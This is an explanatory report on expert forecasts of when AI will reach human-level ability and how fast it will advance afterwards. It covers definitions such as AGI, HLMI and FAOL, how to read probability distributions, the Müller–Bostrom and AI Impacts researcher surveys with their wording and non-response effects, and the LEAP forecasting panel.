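# Combining expert views on when AI will surpass human abilities and how fast it will advance afterwards

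## What is being forecast, and why there is little direct evidence

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence try to estimate when AI will match or surpass people across most kinds of work, and how fast it will improve after that. Academic survey teams, forecasting platforms, research institutes and the heads of AI companies all publish such forecasts. Their answers to the first question range from "it has already happened" to the next century, and governments and companies make plans based on these forecasts.

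The arrival date is the year in which AI first meets a stated definition of human-level or better ability. Writers usually call forecasts of this date "AI timelines". Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after the arrival date. Most authors express it as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. An early arrival does not imply a fast takeoff. For example, human-level AI might arrive in 2029 but superintelligence only in 2050, if a shortage of chips or of experimental results slows research. Human-level AI might instead arrive in 2050, with superintelligence following within months because the new systems take over AI research.

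*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American policy institute RAND, describes two ways to define "fast" and "slow" takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines them by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth instead, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would involve very fast growth. Models of takeoff depend heavily on the returns to software research, written r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative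 research input makes the software four times as efficient; if r is 0.5, it makes the software only about 1.4 times as efficient.

### What counts as human-level AI

Much of the confusion about dates begins with the name of the target. The systems in this table are imaginary.

| Term | Definition | Would meet it | Would not meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | At or above human level across most cognitive work; wordings vary | Software that can take over most office jobs, and learn an unfamiliar one, but cannot lay a brick | A prover of deep theorems that cannot keep a small firm's books for a year |
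| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Müller and Bostrom's survey defines it | Carries out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | A machine as good as the average worker in seven professions out of ten | A machine that outdoes every radiologist and can do nothing else |
| HLMI, as the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers define it | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Software and robots that outperform and undercut lawyers, surgeons and plumbers alike | Machines that beat people at every desk job but not at plumbing |
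| Full automation of labour (FAOL), in the AI Impacts surveys | Every occupation could be fully automated | Machines able to do every job from start to finish, even while employers keep their staff | Machines able to do every job except nursing |
| Transformative AI | Changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution | A system that doubles the pace of technological progress, though it fails at many ordinary jobs | A brilliant system that its owner never puts to use |
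| Superintelligence | Greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work | A system as far ahead of leading scientists and lawyers as they are of beginners | A chess program, or a system that only equals the top expert in each field |

Two forecasters who agree about everything else will give different dates if one is forecasting "most work" and the other "every task". If we list the year in which machines overtake people at each human task, the date for "most" is the middle year on the list and the date for "every" is the last. AI ability is uneven, so the last year can fall decades after the middle one. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a system ahead of humans in 80% of fields may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains in the other 20%.

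Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show the effect. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave mid-2028 as his median for an "automated coder". This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Another of his 2026 forecasts has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

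Wording can also change the forecast date when the event being forecast barely changes. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Most of the 69-year gap must therefore come from how people respond to the question.

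The RAND review is unreliable on this point. Sarma and colleagues state that language models did most of the drafting while human researchers directed and checked it, and that the drafts sometimes conflated distinct concepts. At least one such confusion seems to remain. In discussing the 69-year gap, they apply Müller and Bostrom's lower threshold, "most human professions", to a survey that asked about every task. They also write that FAOL requires economic deployment, but the survey defines it by what machines could do, whether or not anyone has adopted them.

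No definition of AGI will give a precise date for its arrival. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers climbing into it cannot say which step took them inside, though later they all agree that they were in it.

In late 2026 some people think AGI or superintelligence has already arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that AGI was here, but neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, made with the company's model Claude. Specialists in computer-checked proof certified it the next day, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths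 groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Elon Musk then declared that superintelligence had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). LeCun's example rules out HLMI in the "every task" sense but not AGI, because "most cognitive work" is open to interpretation.

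### Existing, being in use, and changing the economy

Forecasts also differ in the stage they refer to, and Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment follows when the capability becomes part of widely used products and workflows. The last stage, the onset of societal transformation, begins when the effects show up at scale in productivity, employment or national security. A capability can exist for some time without being deployed. For example, OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra but abandoned its planned rollout over safety concerns, as Live Science noted in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

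A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no large labour effect until 2045 can both be right. (The pair is a hypothetical example from Sarma and colleagues.) A laboratory could have a system in 2030 that does most office work as well as the staff do. For some years, though, it might cost too much to run for most jobs, the courts might not have settled who pays for its mistakes, and hospitals and banks might still be rebuilding their procedures around it. Employment might then not change much until 2045. That fifteen-year gap would be shorter than the one found in the research on American factories that Sarma and colleagues cite, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first use of electricity.

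The two forecasts are compatible, but that does not make the combination likely. Software spreads through the internet far faster than electric motors spread through factories, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help solve the problems of deploying it. Anyone who expects AGI in 2030 and finds these arguments convincing has reason to doubt the 2045 date. Still, the example shows that stable employment figures in 2031 would not prove the computer scientist wrong.

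### How to read a forecast

A forecast of the arrival date is properly a probability distribution: a share of probability for each year, plus a share for "never". Write F(t) for the probability that AI meets the definition by the end of year t. Then:

- The median is the year in which F reaches 50%.
- The most likely year, or mode, is the year with the largest single share, where F climbs most steeply.
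- The 80% interval runs from the year in which F passes 10% to the year in which it passes 90%. It leaves one chance in ten that the event comes sooner, and one in ten that it comes later or not at all.

Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at the level of top experts, as Ord reports it, shows how much these summaries can differ. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% probability to arrival by then. The median is 2030. The 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050, so neither 2028 nor 2030 should be read as a firm prediction.

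The spread comes from the shape of the curve, which is steep on the early side because the event cannot happen in the past, and thins out slowly on the late side because there is no limit to how late it might come. Kokotajlo puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. If the current term ended with no arrival and no other news, he would have to drop the 28% and rescale the remaining 72%, which would give the next term 35/72, or about 49%. A forecaster can therefore still be consistent after the most likely year passes without the event.

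Some distributions never reach 100%. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, a 2021 essay on transformative AI, gave about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers both arrival after 2100 and the possibility that it never comes. Readers have to check whether a published median accounts for the chance of "never". Many forecasts are also conditional, assuming for example that research is undisrupted or that AI arrives before 2100. If a forecaster gives 20% to "never" and a median year of 2040 assuming AGI does arrive, the unconditional probability of AGI by 2040 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional median falls later, in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

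The condition also matters for Kokotajlo's newest figures. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, was published on 10 November. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The older distribution that Ord reports put the probability of arrival before 2028 between 10% and 27%. That older curve is still useful for learning to read forecasts, but it no longer represents what Kokotajlo expects.

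### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has established that human-level AI, on any demanding definition, has arrived, so forecasters have no earlier case to consult. They can look for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. For example, if 3 of 60 ambitious research programmes reached their goal within twenty years, a forecaster might start by giving a new programme a 5% chance of doing the same. But it is hard to decide which events are similar enough.

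No one can score the long-range forecasts yet, either. A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on short-run questions, so an eminent AI scientist whose predictions haven't been scored doesn't qualify. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether forecasting skill or technical knowledge should count for more in long-range AI forecasts, and accuracy over one year may not carry over to twenty.

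The near-term parts of a long forecast can be checked, though the results are hard to interpret. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by an amount the scenario had not projected until five months later. The most aggressive version of their own model, then less than three months old, had given that speed-up a chance of under 4%. Progress was thus behind the scenario on one measure and ahead on the other, and neither result measures the accuracy of the forecast arrival date.

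In the meantime, people measure stand-ins. One is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system that finishes half of all two-hour tasks has a two-hour horizon at 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real work. Puzzle tests have a similar weakness. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. Live Science reports that the test's organisers do not regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

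Some of the best evidence is private. The November estimate rests on an investigation inside Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow research down, so outsiders can read the conclusion about bottlenecks but cannot check it.

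There are also fewer independent sources than there appear to be. A natural response to disagreement is to pool forecasts, merging them into one by a stated rule. For example, if three people give 10%, 30% and 80% for some year, their average is 40%. Pooling cancels errors only if the errors differ. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates across "independent" methods as a strong signal, but they also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, and this warning deserves more weight. Karnofsky observed in 2021 that no field of experts existed on the question, and many of the technical reports he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then helped to run. When several well-known forecasters moved to earlier dates in November 2026, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, they were largely reacting to the same METR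 report, so treating each forecast as new evidence would count that report several times.

Finally, forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a target that chip makers planned around, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. An early AGI forecast can attract money and talent and so make AGI arrive sooner. It can also frighten people into slowing down. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause, which would make the forecast wrong if it happened. People may also publish dates for reasons other than prediction. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

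## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers' forecasts of when AI will surpass people, and how fast it will improve afterwards, depend heavily on who is asked and how. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a vote at a 2006 conference of AI researchers. Of the 123 voters, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Six years later, Müller and Bostrom asked a different group about a less demanding milestone, and the median estimate was 2040.

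### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers sent a short online questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 of them (31%) answered. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI, in the survey's lower sense of "most human professions", would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, respectively. Respondents then assumed that HLMI existed and estimated the chance that, within 2 years and within 30 years, there would be machines whose ability "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This is close to the usual definition of superintelligence, so these estimates are forecasts of takeoff speed.

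| Group | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
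| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The bottom row depends heavily on attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the answers and were the most confident of a fast takeoff. With the four groups weighted equally, the average of their medians for 30 years is about 64%. The pooled answers support the statement in Müller and Bostrom's abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, but the most-cited authors, of whom only 29 responded, were evenly split on it.

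The medians also hide some disagreement. The mean probability given to a takeoff within 2 years was 19%, nearly twice the median, because a minority thought one quite likely. Müller and Bostrom also excluded anyone who answered "never" from their averages. Only 4% did so for the 50% date, so including them would barely move the median, but 16.5% did so for the 90% date.

### The AI Impacts surveys

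AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It contacts people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016. AI Impacts collected the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures here come from an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

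| When researchers answered | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | 104 or 105 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The double entries come from small differences between publications, or within one, and don't affect the conclusions. Each date is based on only some of the respondents, because AI Impacts gives most questions to random subsets. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. In 2016, only 97 answered about FAOL.

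Between 2016 and 2024 the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are a change of opinion. Nearly all of that change came after 2022, with the largest jump in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts widened its sample from two publication venues to six in that time, but this explains very little of the change, since in 2023 the HLMI dates from authors at the two original conferences differed from everyone else's by about three months.

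Why the researchers changed their minds is less clear. AI Impacts also asks about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for the 32 tasks in both rounds moved earlier by one year on average, while the expected date for HLMI moved earlier by thirteen years. Between 2016 and 2023, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks moved later, even though the date for HLMI moved earlier. These forecasts could be consistent if, for example, researchers thought that the new language models had shortened the time between the last of these tasks and full generality. But a general change of mood could also explain the pattern, and the surveys don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

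If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next. Two large revisions in a row towards earlier dates are therefore weak evidence that researchers were adjusting too slowly, and that a survey taken today would give a date before 2042. The 2024 answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

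### How individual answers become one curve

Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is the median of the dates their respondents gave, while AI Impacts' 2047 is the year when an averaged probability curve reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues calculate the 2047 date in four steps.

1. Each respondent supplies three points, each of which pairs a year with a probability. An example would be 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090.
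2. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to the three points. The cumulative curves in this family start at zero, climb, and level off towards 100%. Two numbers fix the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis, and the analysts look for the pair that best matches the respondent's points.
3. For every future year, they average the probabilities on all the fitted curves.
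4. They read off the year in which this average reaches 50%.

If n people answered and Fᵢ(t) is the i-th person's probability of arrival within t years, the group's curve is F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n. The published date is the t at which F(t) = 0.5.

Suppose three researchers give 50% dates that are 10, 20 and 1,000 years away. Each is assigned the simplest gamma curve, on which the chance that the event has not yet happened halves every 10, 20 or 1,000 years. After 20 years the three curves give probabilities of 75%, 50% and 1%, which average 42%. The average reaches 50% after about 28 years, when the curves give 86%, 62% and 2%. The sceptic's curve adds almost nothing this early, so the other two must average about 75% before the group reaches 50%. The group's date is therefore eight years later than the middle researcher's. A plain average of the three dates would be 343 years, which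 is a good reason to average the curves instead.

Like this sceptic, people who answer "never" make the combined forecast later. In the 2023 analysis, Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference.

Another analyst could reasonably make other choices at each step. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines such choices for the AI Impacts data, and AI Impacts now lists a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code. Using the middle curve in each year instead of the average would give the three imaginary researchers a group date of 20 years, not 28. Treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and averaging their curves would put the date from the 2023 survey somewhere between 2047 and 2116. The choice of curve matters most beyond the last point that respondents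 supplied, because only the formula constrains the curve there.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Whether a survey question fixes the probabilities or the years is known to affect the answers. AI Impacts gives a random half of its respondents fixed probabilities and asks for the years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). It gives the other half fixed years and asks for the probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). A person with a settled opinion would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

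In the 2023 survey, respondents asked to name the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a 50% chance of existing put it at 2040, while answers from those asked for its probability by given years put it at 2057. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two. Grace and colleagues also found that asking for probabilities produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

So rewording the question without changing its meaning moved the date by 17 years, more than the widely noticed 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. The drop is still real, because AI Impacts used both wordings in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 dates implied a shorter wait (34 years) than the combined answer from 2022 (37 years). Comparisons between rounds are therefore more trustworthy than any single date.

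Grace and colleagues report the effect but do not establish its cause. A plausible guess is that most respondents have no probability distribution in mind and invent one when asked. Someone asked for the year with an "even chance" picks one that feels imaginable, perhaps within a career. Someone asked for the probability "within 20 years" who feels unsure gives a low number because it seems cautious. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, which fits this guess. If the guess is right, neither wording elicits respondents' true opinions, and averaging the two results is a convention.

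### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger, at 56 to 104 years. By the argument in Section 1, the two events should nearly coincide, because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it, and Portfolio reports the same view of the 2024 figures.

Slow adoption by employers should not explain it, because both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", though respondents may have ignored that instruction.

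Grace and colleagues point to two differences in the questionnaire. The first is that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering about FAOL could allow for wars and bans. This can explain only part of the gap of about seventy years. A 20% chance of a disruption that stops AI for good would move the 50% date to the year that would otherwise have had a 62.5% chance, as with the 20% chance of "never" in section 1. For most people, that would delay the date by some years, but by much less than the gap.

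The other difference is that, before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will give a later date for automating all jobs. If this explains the gap, the FAOL answers are the more careful ones, because the HLMI respondents may have pictured typical tasks and overlooked the harder ones. That would be a reason to take the later dates seriously.

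The hardest case cannot be the full explanation either, because in the 2023 results the 50% dates for surgeon and for AI researcher, each a single job, already fall after the date for HLMI. The respondents as a group thus expected machines to do every task before they could do the job of an AI researcher. The word "occupation" seems to make people think of judgment, responsibility and unresolved details, while "task" makes them think of something like a benchmark. The jobs respondents named as the last to be automated fit this. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, so many researchers chose work much like their own.

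Part of the gap also comes from the curve fitting. In the 2023 survey, the estimated chance reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. The curves separate more at later dates, where less data constrains them. The fixed-year version of the occupation questions asked about dates up to 50 years away, but the FAOL curve crosses 50% after 93 years. For the half of respondents who got that version, the crossing point therefore comes from the gamma formula rather than their answers. The year 2116 is best read as "a long time after HLMI" rather than as a precise year.

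One independent check comes from AI Impacts, which asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. An area that covered 40% in ten years would need another fifteen to cover the remaining 60% at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But the question concerns separate research areas, and all of them could reach human level while plenty of work remains that belongs to none of them. The result favours the HLMI date slightly, but not enough to discard the FAOL date. The year 2042 alone is an incomplete summary of what AI researchers expect, because a different question in the same survey gave 2098.

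### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts also asked about takeoff speed. The table gives median answers, with Müller and Bostrom's for comparison.

| Question | 2012–13 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI vastly better than humans in all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 75% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of dramatically faster technological progress worldwide within 2 years of HLMI | – | 20% | 20% | 20% |
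| The same within 30 years | – | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | – | about even | about even | about even |

Portfolio's account of the 2024 round covers dates and risks but not speed.

According to the argument in the last row, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent chose the 41% to 60% band for the chance that this argument is broadly correct. Someone may accept that an explosion could happen and still doubt that it will, so this answer is not an estimate of the chance of an explosion. When AI Impacts asked how likely a dramatic acceleration within two years was, the median answer was 20%. Grace and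 colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight.

The 2023 medians imply a rough distribution for takeoff speed, with a 10% chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI, 50% between 2 and 30 years, and 40% later or never. The corresponding figures are 10%, 65% and 25% for Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and 5%, 45% and 50% for the most-cited authors among them. These splits are approximate, since the medians for 2 and for 30 years may come from different people. The middle band is also wide enough to include takeoffs of 3 and 25 years, which would call for quite different preparations.

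Between 2016 and 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, researchers brought their HLMI date forward by 14 years, but four of their five median answers about the speed of progress afterwards did not change. The fifth, the chance of superintelligence within 30 years, rose from 50% to 60%. This supports treating when HLMI will arrive and how fast AI will advance afterwards as separate questions.

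The stability of these estimates may equally be a sign that respondents are not thinking very hard. The AI Impacts definition of HLMI is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. It requires machines to beat human workers at every task, not just match typical workers in most professions. Such machines are closer to superintelligence, so the AI Impacts respondents should have given higher probabilities of reaching it within each period. They gave the same 10% for 2 years and lower figures for 30. The samples and the wording of the target differ, but respondents may also write "10%" when they mean "unlikely, though I can't rule it out".

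Interviews reveal more of the reasoning behind such numbers. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) largely agreed that AI tools would first make human researchers faster, then take over parts of projects under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence, but they disagreed widely about when it would come and how quickly.

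### Who answers, and how much they can know

Most people invited to these surveys do not respond. The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Critics suspect that people who find talk of human-level AI silly ignore the invitation, which could bias the results considerably. For example, if the 15% who answered in 2023 gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, and the other 85% would have given 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 33%.

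AI Impacts replies that it tried to prevent non-response bias and then checked for it. In 2023 it paid each participant $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who answered with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who answered, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. Most such traits had no clear connection with forecasts of HLMI, but region did. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, and people in Asia were slightly less likely to answer, so a correction would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

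They add that very few respondents had thought a great deal about the subject, which counts against the idea that enthusiasts dominated the sample. That reply is convincing on this point, but it is weaker against the possibility of a slight bias toward people interested in the subject. Two researchers with the same age, employer and citation count can still differ in whether they find the subject worth 15 minutes of their time, and comparing public records won't detect that difference.

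Another objection is that the surveys may miss researchers at frontier companies. AI Impacts selects people by publication, and these companies publish less and less in the venues it draws on. According to Portfolio, the survey team says that the companies' staff are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. These staff see new systems months before anyone else. If they expect earlier dates, as the heads of their companies do, the survey's dates are too late to reflect what the field as a whole knows. But their careers and shares also depend on AI succeeding, so leaving them out removes some bias as well as some knowledge. Grace and colleagues can better answer concerns about selection among published researchers, because neither citation count nor years in the field made a significant difference to HLMI dates in 2023.

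Each round also uses a new sample, so a shift between rounds can reflect different people as well as changed minds. Standing panels such as LEAP, covered in the next section, avoid that problem. A newer but much smaller poll does little to fill the gap since 2024. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even if the 103 were a random sample, that percentage could be off by about eight points. Cybernews also used a much less demanding definition than HLMI, so the result doesn't show whether the 2042 date has moved.

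The last objection is that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Grace and colleagues largely concede this. They note that subject experts have forecast poorly in other fields, that respondents disagree so widely that most must be wrong, and that the effects of question wording are a bad sign. The individual curves plotted in *2022 ai expert survey results* cover almost every combination of date and probability. Grace and colleagues defend the surveys on the grounds that researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and that an average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. They present the surveys as one noisy source among several.

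Averaging cannot remove an error that people share, though. The 17-year effect of wording is such an error, because it shifts the answers of whole groups in the same direction. Respondents may also share mistaken beliefs about which abilities are hard for machines. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics or routinely produce publishable theorems. Nine months later, as Grace and colleagues note, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so this result meets neither mathematical milestone. But if machines master research mathematics well before they write bestsellers, the respondents will have shared a mistake about which would come first.

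## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

A forecasting panel repeatedly asks the same people for probabilities and written reasons, then scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. A prediction platform works in much the same way, but anyone can sign up and revise their forecasts at any time. Both avoid some weaknesses of the AI Impacts surveys, which draw a new sample each round and don't score the answers.

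A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

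### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest panel on AI belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, ran the tournaments that first identified superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. LEAP began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry.

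These professions gave much the same answers in the first three waves. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individuals disagreed far more. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave 30% or less.

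The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened at all. The table shows the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

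| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year with a 50% chance, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Years with a 25% and a 75% chance, if that happens | 2039 and 2065 | – | – |
| Year with a 50% chance that AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it is, since the median expert gave a 20% chance that the panel would not agree on AGI this century. Even with the condition, 2050 is surprisingly late. AI researchers gave 2042 for HLMI in December 2024, and LEAP's AGI should arrive before HLMI because it doesn't include physical work. Some of the difference may come from LEAP's extra requirements that the system be on sale and that most of the panel recognise it. Many of LEAP's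 panellists also don't build AI, but that is a weaker explanation because different professions gave similar forecasts in the early waves.

A footnote to "AGI timelines" in the institute's summary gives a different definition, the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The footnote may belong to another question, about when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would come true. The summary lists that question among the wave's topics but gives no result for it. The 2050 and 2047 dates are therefore for AGI under the detailed definition, not for the rapid scenario.

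LEAP has no earlier AGI date to compare with these, but it did repeat a question from its first wave about how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is an 8 on this scale and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more.

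The published highlights of the next two waves, the later of which closed on 7 July 2026, contain no new AGI date. They are still relevant to what happens after human-level AI, because both waves included questions about what would follow if progress were rapid by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the rapid scenario as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. In that scenario, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert also sees a 10% chance of growth of 10% or more.

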